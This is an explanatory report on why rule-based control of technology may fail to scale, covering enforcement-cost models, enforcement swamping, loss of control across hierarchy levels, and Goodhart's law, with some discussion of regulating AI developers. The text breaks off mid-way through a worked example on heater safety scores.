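# Why control does not scale: enforcement costs, gaming, and the limits of compliance-based governance of technology

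## What does it mean to say that control does not scale?

Governments steer the use of technology largely through rules. A legislature or an agency states what a carmaker, a chemical plant or a software company must do, officials check whether it does so, and a company that breaks the rule pays a fine or loses a licence. Control here means directing what people and firms do through rules backed by checks and penalties. Much of it is compliance-based governance, in which the regulator states requirements and verifies that each regulated party meets them. Engineers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) also use "control" for the technical containment of an AI system, which means limiting what it can reach, watching what it does and shutting it down if need be. In this report, the term applies to the people and firms that build and use such systems, not to the systems themselves.

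An old complaint about control is that it works on a small scale and fails on a large one. The complaint usually comes as a single slogan, but it bundles together three claims that need separate tests:

1. Control requires enforcement (detecting breaches of a rule and imposing consequences for them), and enforcement costs money and skill.
2. Control gives the people under it a reason to manipulate it.
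3. People can game the measures on which control relies.

Gaming means improving a measured result without improving what the measure stands for, and it need not break any rule. The claim about manipulation concerns motive, while the claim about gaming concerns opportunity, and one can exist without the other. A factory owner may have every reason to understate the smoke from a chimney but little chance to do so if a sealed meter inside the chimney measures it. Cost is a separate issue, since a test can be very cheap to run and very easy to cheat. The three claims also need different evidence. Testing the claim about cost requires counting inspectors and money as the number of regulated firms rises. Testing the claim about manipulation requires comparing what firms do when watched with what they do otherwise, and testing the claim about gaming requires an independent reading of what the measure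 was supposed to track.

The claims about enforcement costs, gaming and the limits of compliance could all be true without showing that control does not scale. A teacher with a class of ten already faces all three problems, because marking takes up evenings, pupils have a reason to cheat, and they can cram for the tests. The conclusion also requires that these problems grow with size faster than the means of dealing with them, and most of the disagreement is about whether they do.

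### Regulators, inspections, audits and sanctions

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, divides regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences in *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). The regulator makes the rule and applies the consequences. It is usually a legislature or a government agency, though Coglianese also counts trade associations, standards bodies and firms that set rules for their own staff. The target is whoever must obey. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written for the regulation of hazardous industries, uses "regulator" only for government bodies and adds a third task, monitoring compliance, where most of the problems begin.

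The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), a set of principles for its member countries, defines an inspection as any visit or check by authorised officials, whether of products, premises, activities or documents. Its definition of "enforcement" includes advice and guidance, which is broader than the sense used here. The OECD acknowledges that inspections "cannot be everywhere" and advises governments to leave compliance to markets and civil society where possible. Inspectorates need trained staff as well as money, and the OECD's checklist for them calls for substantial training in both general inspection skills and technical ones.

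An audit is a more systematic examination of whether a firm's records, procedures and conduct meet a standard. The examiner may be an official, the firm's own staff, or a private third party whom the firm often chooses and pays. Audits vary widely in scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) contrasts current outside assessments of leading AI companies, which mostly test what a model can do, with audits that would examine the whole organisation, including its security and governance. According to the paper, only a small number of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies are able to do either.

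A sanction is the consequence for a breach. The US National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which sets out how federal agencies must act, counts as sanctions not only fines but also the taking of property, the withholding of relief, and any requirement or limit that affects a person's freedom. Coglianese distinguishes lump-sum penalties from penalties that rise with the size of the breach, as an emissions tax does. Under a lump-sum penalty, a firm that is going to miss the limit anyway has no reason to miss it by less.

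### Four kinds of rule

Commands come in a few main kinds, and rules on car exhaust illustrate two of them. A government can require every new car to have a specific type of catalytic converter, the device that makes exhaust gases less toxic. Or it can set an emission standard and let carmakers decide how to meet it. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues use these examples in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* to distinguish a required technique from a required result.

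A third kind of rule requires a management process. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. Rules can require a technique while the firm is acting, a result in its output, or a process while it is still planning. One of their examples of the third kind is a chemical safety rule that the US workplace safety agency adopted in 1992, after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The rule covers firms that handle more than a set amount of listed chemicals. Each firm must work out what could go wrong in each of its processes, rank the dangers, write operating procedures for normal running and emergencies, certify those procedures every year, and arrange a compliance audit every three years. The agency leaves the choice of safeguards to the firm.

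Finally, some rules require firms to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in 2026, is one of two state laws that *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes as placing transparency and safety obligations on developers of the most advanced models. Coglianese and Lazer would not make disclosure a separate category. They treat it as the goal of a rule when the purpose is to inform the public, and as an elementary form of required management process when the purpose is to make managers notice and reduce the harm their firm does.

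Each kind of rule is hard to check for a different reason. An inspector can easily see whether a converter is installed, but its presence is only a proxy for clean air (something measurable that a rule uses in place of its actual goal), and a broken converter looks much like a working one. An emission limit is closer to the goal, but checking it requires a measurement taken at a particular time under particular conditions. If a rule requires a process, the inspector has to judge whether the plan is good and whether people follow it. *Management-Based Regulation* recommends such rules for industries where firms differ widely and outputs are hard to monitor, but acknowledges that nobody is quite sure what "good management" consists of. If a rule requires disclosure, an inspector can easily check that a firm has filed a report, but verifying the report is much harder.

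### Four things that can grow

"Scale" is as loose a word as "control". At least four different things can grow, and a regime that can handle growth in one may fail when another grows.

Most obviously, control gets harder as the number of parties grows. Ten large coal-fired power stations are easier to watch than several million motorists. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) notes that spreading AI development among more parties reduces the concentration of power but may make enforcement harder. But the number of parties is partly the rule-maker's choice. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal covers only the most sophisticated AI systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Few organisations can spend that much, so a regulator would have few to watch.

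Scale also includes the number of levels an instruction passes through. It may go from a legislature to an agency, a regional office, an inspector, a head office and a plant manager before it reaches the worker who operates a valve. Some of its intent can be lost at each step, which is usually called control loss. The number of levels can rise while the number of firms stays the same, for instance when a government delegates checking to the states and the states delegate it to contractors.

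People can also put more skill and effort into gaming, with no change in numbers or levels. The same ten firms can hire better lawyers and engineers next year, and will if the stakes rise. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) expects this under laws that sort AI systems into risk classes, where a firm can escape the high-risk class by splitting a system into modules or relabeling it, without making anything safer. Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops working once it becomes a target, describes this kind of growth.

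The last is the speed of technical change. American meat inspection is a good example because the old method would have struggled even if the number of plants had never changed. Federal inspectors had to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff". Then processing became faster and more inventive, which made new demands on inspectors' time, and public concern shifted to microbes, which nobody can reliably see or smell. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture responded by requiring each meat and poultry plant to analyse its own hazards, set limits at the critical points and keep records.

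### When is a rising cost a failure to scale?

It is tempting to say that control fails to scale whenever it costs more to control more people. But almost everything costs more when there is more of it. What matters is whether the cost rises in proportion to numbers or faster than that. Suppose a regulator spends $C$ on governing $N$ parties, and write

$$C = C_0 N^{\beta}$$

where $C_0$ is the cost of governing one party. If the exponent $\beta$ equals 1, twice as many firms cost twice as much to police and the cost per firm stays where it was. If $\beta$ is below 1, the cost per firm falls as numbers grow. If it is above 1, the cost per firm keeps climbing, and past some size the rule costs more than it is worth. Only this last case is a failure to scale in the strict sense.

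The cost of enforcement per firm should fall, at least at first, as the number of firms grows, because some of the costs are fixed. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, separate fixed costs, which do not depend on how many people break the law, from variable costs, which do. A testing laboratory, for example, costs about the same to set up for ten carmakers as for twenty. Mulligan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, build a model on such fixed costs. It predicts that a regulation is more likely to exist in places where it would affect more people, because the fixed cost is spread among them.

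A cost that rises only in proportion to the number of firms can still cause problems if the budget doesn't keep up. If an agency keeps fifty inspectors while the number of firms doubles, the detection probability (the chance that the agency finds and sanctions a given breach, written $p$) will roughly halve. A government could fix this by spending the same amount per firm as before, though critics may well describe the budget shortfall as control failing to scale.

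Measured exponents are rare. Two of the clearer sets come from websites, where every act of enforcement leaves a record. Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-up Systems at Scale*, examined 107,006 communities on the discussion site Reddit, the largest with over ten million users, and measured enforcement by the number of comments moderators removed. Removals and comments both grew faster than membership, with exponents between 1.12 and 1.18. At 1.18, a community ten times as large has about fifteen times as many removals, or about 50% more per member. Automated moderation had an exponent of 0.95, too close to 1 to distinguish from proportional growth.

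This is a failure to scale in the strict sense if removals are counted per member. But members of large communities also comment more, so there is more to police. Comments grew at nearly the same rate as removals, and the number of removals per comment hardly changed. Whether control is falling behind therefore depends on whether removals are counted per member or per comment.

The pattern on Wikipedia is different. *What makes Individual I's a Collective We; Coordination mechanisms & costs* (Yoon, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which shares some authors with the Reddit study, found that activity scales with the number of contributors to an article with an exponent of about 0.9 for administrators and 0.7 for bots. Ten times the contributors therefore brings only about eight times the supervision and five times the automated rule enforcement. Disputes grow faster than the number of contributors.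 The exponent is 1.3 both for contributors undoing one another's edits and for the length of discussion pages, so ten times the contributors brings about twenty times as much of each. The paper's explanation for the slower growth in supervision is that contributors form clusters, the number of clusters grows more slowly than the number of people, and administrators look after clusters.

The two results do not quite contradict each other, because one measures removed comments and the other measures administrators' edits. Both also concern volunteers looking after text, which is different from inspecting a refinery. Still, they make it hard to believe that a single exponent describes control in general. They also cover only growth in numbers. Plotting cost against the skill of the people gaming a rule, or against the speed of technical change, would first require a unit for each, so claims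 about those kinds of growth tend to rest on cases and argument.

### Who makes the claim, and who resists it

Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argued that officials distort both the information they pass up and the orders they pass down, and that these distortions often accumulate as an organisation adds levels. He also proposed, only half in jest, a law that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another. These were hypotheses from a model of self-interested officials, and the very short paper offered almost no evidence for them.

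Economists of regulation approached the problem through cost. Stigler (1974) wrote in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that "all prescriptions of behavior for individuals require enforcement", and since enforcement is costly, a society settles for as much compliance as it thinks it can afford. This is a reason not to expect perfect enforcement at any size, which is a weaker claim than that enforcement gets harder with size. In fiscal 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission, checking the labels on furs and textiles, inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. If that sum covers the inspections, it comes to about $100 a plant, which is modest. Stigler objected more sharply that the agency had no criterion for telling whether this was the right amount of enforcement. Better criteria are hard to find. In food safety, for example, the OECD points out that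 inspectors neither prepare the food nor eat it, so a change in the number of people falling ill is difficult to trace back to their work.

Critics of AI rules are the newest group, and they do not all mean the same thing. Paz uses complex systems theory to argue that because regulated firms adapt, compliance can rise while the harm moves somewhere less visible, and that more enforcement of the same rules would not help. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, see limits both in command-and-control regulation of AI and in leaving the job to industry. They propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from them. Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but objects to the idea of restraining AI development worldwide. Nuclear inspectors can visit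 enrichment plants and weigh uranium, but a training run on rented computers is hard to tell from outside apart from other computing work, such as weather forecasting.

Koonin argues partly from numbers, counting dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions working on AI. But his main point would apply even to a single hidden laboratory, because if inspectors can see nothing, $p$ is close to zero however much the inspectorate spends. The Carnegie Endowment's cost figures count against this, since a billion-dollar project is difficult to run from a bedroom, where Koonin thinks a dangerous system could be built. Whether developers can hide the systems that regulators worry about therefore depends largely on how long those systems stay expensive to build.

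Critics of the claim mostly cite rules that governments enforced widely at bearable cost. Their favourite international example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which curbed the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. One such case refutes the claim that control never scales, but it is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that control breaks down when there are many parties, breaches are hard to see and the technology keeps changing.

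## What does it cost to enforce a rule as numbers and levels grow?

A regulator can enforce a rule without catching every firm that breaks it, as long as firms expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it. The cost of enforcement depends on the number of firms, how well they hide what they do, how large a fine they could pay, and how many layers of staff separate the regulator's head office from its inspectors. A simple economic model covers all of these except the layers of staff, which need a separate model.

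### Gains, fines and the chance of getting caught

Suppose that a firm would gain $g$ by breaking a rule, perhaps because it saves the price of a filter. The regulator finds the breach and imposes a fine $f$ with probability $p$, so breaking the rule costs the firm $pf$ on average. A firm that cares only about money, and neither likes nor dislikes risk, breaks the rule if

$$g > pf.$$

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave as his first rule that a punishment should outweigh the profit of the offence. He also held that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be".

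The same reasoning sets the size of the fine. If a breach does harm $h$ and is caught with probability $p$, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) put the right fine at $h/p$ in *law, public enforcement of*. The firm then expects to pay $p \times h/p = h$, so it breaks the rule only if it gains more than everyone else loses.

For example, suppose a polluter would do $10,000 of damage and has an even chance of getting away with it. The fine should be $20,000. If imposing a fine also costs the state $3,000, Polinsky and Shavell add that to the fine, for a total of $23,000. A firm that would save $50,000 by polluting will pollute and risk the fine, and on this theory it should. Legislatures are often stricter. If they want no firm to break the rule, the expected fine has to exceed the largest gain any firm could make by breaking it.

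The state does not always have to pay for enforcement. A customer whose builder walks off the job knows whom to sue, and *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) suggests that this is why victims mostly enforce contracts themselves. But someone with asthma cannot tell which of forty chimneys is to blame. The state could offer a reward to anyone who finds out, but then too many people might pursue the same culprits. Private investigators would also struggle to recoup the cost of shared tools such as fingerprint databases. So for many pollution and safety rules, the state pays inspectors.

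### Why not inspect rarely and fine heavily?

A violator faces the same expected cost, $10 million, whether regulators catch one violator in ten and fine them $100 million or catch one in a hundred and fine them $1 billion. But the second policy needs far fewer inspections, and the fine itself uses hardly any resources because it mostly moves money from one party to another.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article that revived the economics of law enforcement, asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. Enforcement costs rise with the number of convictions, and so with both the probability of conviction, $p$, and the number of offences. If offenders respond only to the product of $p$ and the punishment, $f$, the cheapest policy is to push $p$ "arbitrarily close to zero" and raise $f$ to match. Taken literally,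 this would solve the problem of enforcement costs, because a few inspectors and a very large fine could govern any number of firms.

Becker saw reasons why rare and heavy punishment might not work. Juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is extreme. Data on seven serious crimes also suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In Becker's framework, this means that offenders like risk, so a small chance of a huge penalty deters them poorly. Becker thought the case for rare and heavy punishment was even stronger for people who dislike risk. Polinsky and Shavell's 2008 survey concludes nearly the opposite, because it counts the burden of living with a small chance of ruin as a harm to society. The best fine for people who dislike risk may then be well below the maximum.

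The violator's wealth is a harder limit to overcome, because nobody can pay more than they have. Once the fine equals everything the violator owns, the regulator can raise the expected fine only by raising $p$, which means paying for more or better inspections. If the gain from a breach exceeds everything the violator owns, fines alone cannot deter it, even when detection is certain.

This limit also helps explain why governments check precautions instead of waiting for accidents. If a leaking tank has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion spill, a firm worth $100 million cannot pay for the spill, but the expected harm from keeping the tank is only $10 million. If inspectors catch one bad tank in ten, a fine of $100 million matches that expected harm, and the firm can just about pay it. This approach adds the cost of inspecting tanks.

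Raising fines can also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell point out that violators facing larger fines will work harder to avoid detection and to keep their money, for instance by hiding assets. Suppose a regulator raises a fine from $100 million to $150 million, and firms respond by concealing breaches so well that the chance of a fine drops from 10% to 6%. The expected fine then falls from $10 million to $9 million. Whether this happens in a given industry is an empirical question.

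Full deterrence may not be worth its cost even when a regulator can afford it. When the expected fine equals the harm, firms on the verge of breaking the rule would gain about as much as the harm they would do. If slightly less inspection lets a few of them go ahead, society loses almost nothing and saves money. The best detection probability is therefore a little too low to deter everyone who ought to be deterred. Stigler's remark that a society settles for the compliance it can afford follows from the algebra, so some visible disobedience is not in itself evidence that control has failed to scale.

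### Mistakes

So far the regulator has never accused the wrong firm. Let $\varepsilon_A$ be the chance that a guilty firm gets off after the regulator has picked it out, and $\varepsilon_C$ the chance that an innocent firm, once picked out, has to pay anyway. A firm that breaks the rule now expects to pay $p(1-\varepsilon_A)f$, and a firm that obeys expects to pay $p\varepsilon_C f$. Obedience saves only the difference, so the rule deters a firm only if its gain is no more than

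$$(1 - \varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_C)\,pf.$$

Wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions do exactly the same damage. It is easy to see why letting off the guilty weakens a rule. Convicting the innocent can look like toughness, but if obedient firms pay nearly as often as disobedient ones, obedience buys them very little. With error rates of 10% each way, a fifth of the deterrent is gone. (The formula supposes that innocent firms come under suspicion as often as guilty ones. A competent inspectorate should do better than that, in which case wrongful convictions matter less.)

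A regulator that rushes its cases to handle more of them raises $p$ but probably also raises both kinds of error, which is one way that cheap enforcement can become expensive.

### A thousand firms

Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms, each of which would gain $10 million a year by breaking a rule. A court could collect at most $100 million from any one firm. Each inspection costs $500,000 and has a 50% chance of catching a firm that is breaking the rule. The example also assumes that inspectors choose firms at random and that firms cannot predict the visits, which often isn't true in practice.

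The regulator needs a 10% chance of imposing the $100 million fine to cancel out a $10 million gain, assuming that firms obey when they would only break even by cheating. Because an inspection misses half of breaches, inspectors must visit 20% of the firms, which means 200 inspections costing $100 million a year. If the policy works, every firm obeys and there are no fines to collect, so taxes or fees must fund the inspections. If courts could collect $1 billion instead, 20 inspections costing $10 million would be enough, which illustrates Becker's argument.

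In general, if one inspection costs $c$ and finds a share $d$ of breaches, governing $N$ firms costs

$$C = \frac{c\,g}{d\,f}\,N.$$

The fraction is the cost per firm. It does not contain $N$, so in this model the total cost of enforcement rises in proportion to the number of firms.

If the number of firms triples while the budget stays at $100 million, the 200 inspections reach only one firm in fifteen. The chance of a fine falls to 3.3%, and a firm that breaks the rule expects to pay $3.3 million for a gain of $10 million. Since every firm in the example faces the same gain and the same expected fine, all 3,000 now break the rule. In a real industry gains differ, so compliance would fall more gradually, and some firms would keep obeying for reasons unrelated to fines. But when inspections per firm fall by two thirds, compliance can still fall by far more than two thirds.

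Better concealment has a similar effect without any new firms. Suppose the original 1,000 firms learn to hide their breaches better, so that an inspection detects a breach a quarter of the time instead of half. With 200 inspections, the chance of a fine drops to 5% and the expected fine to $5 million, so every firm cheats again. The cost of restoring deterrence in each case is as follows.

| Situation | Inspections needed per year | Total cost | Cost per firm |
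|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 firms, inspections find half of breaches | 200 | $100 million | $100,000 |
| The same, with 10% wrongful acquittals and 10% wrongful convictions | 250 | $125 million | $125,000 |
| 3,000 firms, inspections find half of breaches | 600 | $300 million | $100,000 |
| 1,000 firms, inspections find a quarter of breaches | 400 | $200 million | $200,000 |
| 3,000 firms, inspections find a quarter of breaches | 1,200 | $600 million | $200,000 |

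Growth in the number of firms alone is only a budget problem. Concealment is worse because it raises the cost of governing each firm. If a larger industry also hides its breaches better, perhaps because it can support specialists in concealment, the two effects multiply. In the last row, three times as many firms cost six times as much to govern, which means that total cost rises as the number of firms to the power of about 1.6. Enforcement would then fail to scale in the strict sense, although the number of firms would be only part of the cause.

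### When breaches swamp the enforcer

The example also assumes that the regulator can punish every breach it finds. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a report to the US Department of Justice, examines what happens when it cannot. It describes a car park where a thousand commuters can each pay $10 to park legally or park free in spaces meant for shoppers and risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day.

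If everyone parks illegally, each driver has a 10% chance of a ticket, so parking illegally costs $3 on average. That is less than the $10 for a paid space, so nobody has a reason to change. If everyone parks legally, anyone who uses the shoppers' spaces is sure to get a ticket, so again nobody has a reason to change. The same drivers, attendant and fines can therefore produce either outcome, depending on how many drivers park illegally at the start. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers, where the expected cost of a ticket is exactly $10. Drivers gradually return to the paid spaces if the number is lower, but if it is higher, each additional illegal parker reduces the others' chance of a ticket. Kleiman calls this "enforcement swamping".

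The same thing can happen to the 1,000 firms. Suppose the regulator still carries out 200 inspections a year but has lawyers for only 20 cases. With up to 200 violators, inspectors find no more than about 20 breaches, so the lawyers can pursue them all and each violator still faces a 10% chance of a fine. Beyond 200, the chance falls. If all 1,000 firms break the rule, inspectors find about 100 breaches, the lawyers pursue 20, and the chance is only 2%.

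Swamping makes it harder to restore obedience after an industry grows. Suppose the industry triples while the regulator's budget stays fixed, every firm starts to cheat, and the legislature then triples the budget. The regulator now has 600 inspections and 60 prosecutions for 3,000 firms, the same ratio as before the growth. But inspectors find about 300 breaches, the lawyers can take only 60 of them, and the chance of a fine is still 2%. The budget per firm that once kept firms obedient is not enough to make them obedient again.

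One remedy is a temporary surge in enforcement. With four attendants in Kleiman's car park, each illegal parker faces an expected fine of $12, and some start parking legally. Once 200 have done so, the expected fine for the remaining 800 rises to $15. When nearly everyone parks legally, three of the attendants can move to another car park. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) conclude in *The dynamics of deterrence* that raising the chance of punishment in this way can reduce how much punishment people actually receive.

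The other remedy, announcing in advance who will be punished first, needs no extra staff. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a blog post by Kleiman on The Volokh Conspiracy, illustrates it with a game between two players, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it. If the enforcer announces that Al will be punished whenever both break the rule, Al obeys. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he obeys too. In principle, this works for a list of any length, because nobody wants to be the first violator on it.

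With 3,000 firms, the regulator would start with 600. Visiting a fifth of them takes 120 inspections and turns up about 60 breaches, which the lawyers can handle, so these 600 firms face the full 10% chance of a fine. Once they obey, they still need visits but no longer need lawyers, and the regulator can add another 600. After five rounds, it is using all 600 inspections and the whole industry obeys, on a budget too small to have achieved this all at once. The regulator must, however, tell firms whether it is enforcing the rule against them yet, and then follow through. Kleiman warns that an agency that bluffs will have to punish more people later to make its threats believable again. The regulator may also struggle to explain to the first 600 firms why their competitors can break the same rule.

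It is uncertain how much of this holds outside the model. Kleiman cites an American probation programme and a local crackdown on drug dealing as signs that it is feasible. Less encouragingly, *From Enforcement to Resilience*, a study of Indonesian patrols in the North Natuna Sea, found that illegal fishing fell while patrols were intense and returned when they eased off. This may not contradict the theory, because a temporary surge has a lasting effect only if normal enforcement is strong enough to catch the occasional violator once the others have stopped. If a lone boat can usually slip past the normal patrols, compliance will not last after the surge ends.

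Preventing an illegal market seems to cost less than shrinking one. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, use a model of illicit tobacco to show that enforcement has more effect before an illegal market has grown than after. This supports paying for inspectors of a new technology before the industry is large, even though they seem to have little to do at that stage.

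Swamping gives another reason to doubt Becker's maximal fines. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, study an enforcer that must hire its staff before it knows how many people will offend. If moderate and severe offences carry the same maximum penalty, people who offend during a crime wave may as well commit the severe one. A lighter penalty for moderate offences reduces the damage during a wave, but in quiet times it can tempt people to offend who would otherwise have obeyed.

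### What gets lost between levels

Two hundred inspections a year are too many for one person, so an agency that carries them out will have regional offices, team leaders and people who check the team leaders. Because distortion accumulates from level to level, Downs argued, officials at the top of a tall hierarchy may get an overly optimistic picture of what happens at the bottom, and much of what junior officials do may have nothing to do with the organisation's goals. He added that senior officials know this, so they fear outside investigations and go to some lengths to avoid them.

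Downs thought that organisations need duplicate channels of information, and ways for the top to bypass the middle, even though both look wasteful. These are also costs of enforcement, because they are used to check on the people who enforce the rules. The need for such checks also leads from one control body to another. Downs's examples were the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office, which existed largely to monitor the rest of the US government and were themselves large organisations with their own levels.

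The economist Oliver Williamson turned this into arithmetic in 1967. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out the model at length. It defines control as the fraction $\alpha$ of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. If every level keeps the same fraction and nothing restores what is lost, then after $m$ steps down the hierarchy the fraction left is

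$$A = \alpha^m.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, an instruction that passes down five levels arrives with $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ of its intent, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed on a story or a picture one after another. In one series, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing of an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

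Large-scale control can still work despite a loss of 41%, because hierarchies get taller much more slowly than they get bigger. If each manager supervises ten people, an organisation needs only one more level to have ten times as many inspectors. At $\alpha = 0.9$, that level loses a tenth of the remaining intent, so ten times the inspectors do about nine times the useful work. The cost of effective inspection therefore grows as the amount of inspection raised to a power of about 1.05. Because this exponent is above 1, control strictly fails to scale, but a regulator might not notice for a long time. The problem is worse if each level loses more, if managers can supervise only a few people, or if a government delegates, which adds levels without adding inspectors.

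The model's harshest assumption is that nothing ever repairs a loss. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend it by arguing that a copy cannot be more faithful than the original. That is true of the owl, but an inspector who receives a garbled memo can look up the regulation. Written rules let everyone copy from the original, and Downs's duplicate channels do something similar for information going up the hierarchy. Neither is perfect, since people misread formal texts too, but both make it doubtful that losses simply multiply. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue, from a computer simulation, that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. The simulation makes this plausible for organisations that work like its equations, but it doesn't show how many do.

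Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied to Williamson that $\alpha$ depends on how supervision works. If workers can tell when someone is watching, they need to work only then, and managers at every level, being workers themselves, can slack off in the same way. If they cannot tell, they all have to behave as though they were always being watched. In that case, Calvo and Wellisz argued, loss of control between levels does not limit the size of a firm. As with the inspectors in the bet at the start of this section, managers whose checks are unpredictable influence conduct even when they are not checking.

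Economists have not settled the dispute. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that a 1981 paper by Camacho and White refuted Calvo and Wellisz mathematically. Goubko and Mishin briefly review the theory in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (2008) and find theorists on both sides. In one early model, administrative costs rise roughly in line with size, and in a later one, profits keep growing with size despite the loss of control. In Goubko and Mishin's own model, whether a firm has a maximum size depends on how fast a manager's workload and costs rise with the size of the unit below. Both outcomes are possible with reasonable numbers, so theory alone cannot show whether tall hierarchies lose control.

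In a survey of 215 departments, compiled from 2,363 individual questionnaires, control of results passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss. Control of behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depended on local conditions. The data describe managers and their staff, so applying them to regulators is a small extrapolation. But an emission limit in grams per kilometre can plausibly reach an inspector at the bottom of a long chain in much the same form as it left the top, whereas each regional office is likely to have its own idea of good safety management. A large agency therefore has a reason to prefer rules it can state as a number, whether or not the number is a good proxy for what the legislature wanted.

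## Why does a measure stop working once it becomes a target?

Goodhart's law is the idea that a good proxy turns bad because an agency uses it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who was working at the Bank of England when the idea developed. The popular version is broader than the original and covers several separate mechanisms, most of which would operate even if nobody cheated.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

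In May 1971 the Bank of England proposed to stop capping how much each bank could lend and to steer credit mainly through interest rates. The big London banks would also stop fixing their rates as a cartel. The Bank's economists had equations linking the amount of money in the economy to incomes and interest rates. One of them had judged such equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy", as Hacche recalled in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

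The equations soon failed for M3, a broad measure of money that served as the official index. In one half of 1973, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30%, much faster than past experience implied. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) traces the failure to the gap between the interest rates that banks charged and those they paid. The cartel had kept this gap constant, so the old data could not show what would happen if the gap changed. When the banks began to compete, the gap narrowed and at times turned negative. Companies could then make money by borrowing from one bank and depositing the loan in another. These deposits increased M3 but had little to do with spending.

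Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once a government uses it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short account of the law's origins, he called this a throwaway line based on limited observation. He found it striking that the measures of money that governments had chosen as targets seemed to break down the most.

The British episode is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Although M1, a narrower measure that was not the official index, stayed close to its old relationship with incomes and interest rates, M3 might have failed just as badly if nobody had made it official. Goodhart had predicted before the reform that M3 would mislead the Bank, because the reform would shift large sums in and out of the deposits it included. The companies that borrowed in order to deposit were also taking an easy profit, not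 trying to fool the Bank.

Around the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a related law. The more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to track. One of Campbell's examples was police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some they had not committed. This made the statistic less accurate and the justice system worse.

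The popular wording came later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern turned this into "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree. As more students are expected to get one, employers can learn less from it about who is good. This could happen without any corruption, because if the universities did their job and every student learned more, the grade would no longer distinguish between them.

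Goodhart wrote about a statistical relationship that policymakers relied on, and Strathern about a measure's power to tell good from bad. Only Campbell claimed that the measured activity itself gets worse. That claim matters most to a regulator, which can tolerate a score that no longer ranks products well but not one that makes products more dangerous. Goodhart and Campbell also allowed for degrees ("will tend to", "the more"), while Strathern's slogan, the one people usually quote, does not.

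### Four ways for a safety score to fail

In a Goodhart effect, the link between a proxy and its goal weakens once someone uses the proxy to reward or punish people. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term a little more broadly and distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

An invented example illustrates all four. A regulator wants to reduce fires caused by portable electric heaters. In past data, models with cooler casings caused fewer fires. The regulator's laboratory runs one unit of each model for an hour and scores the model by how cool the casing stays. Manufacturers may sell only models that score above a cut-off.

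The regressional mechanism comes from noise. Units of the same model differ, and the laboratory tests only one, so a model's score $M$ is its true safety $G$ plus some luck. Suppose that safety and luck are independent, follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected safety of a model with score $m$ is then

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_{\text{luck}}^2}\,m = \frac{m}{2}.$$

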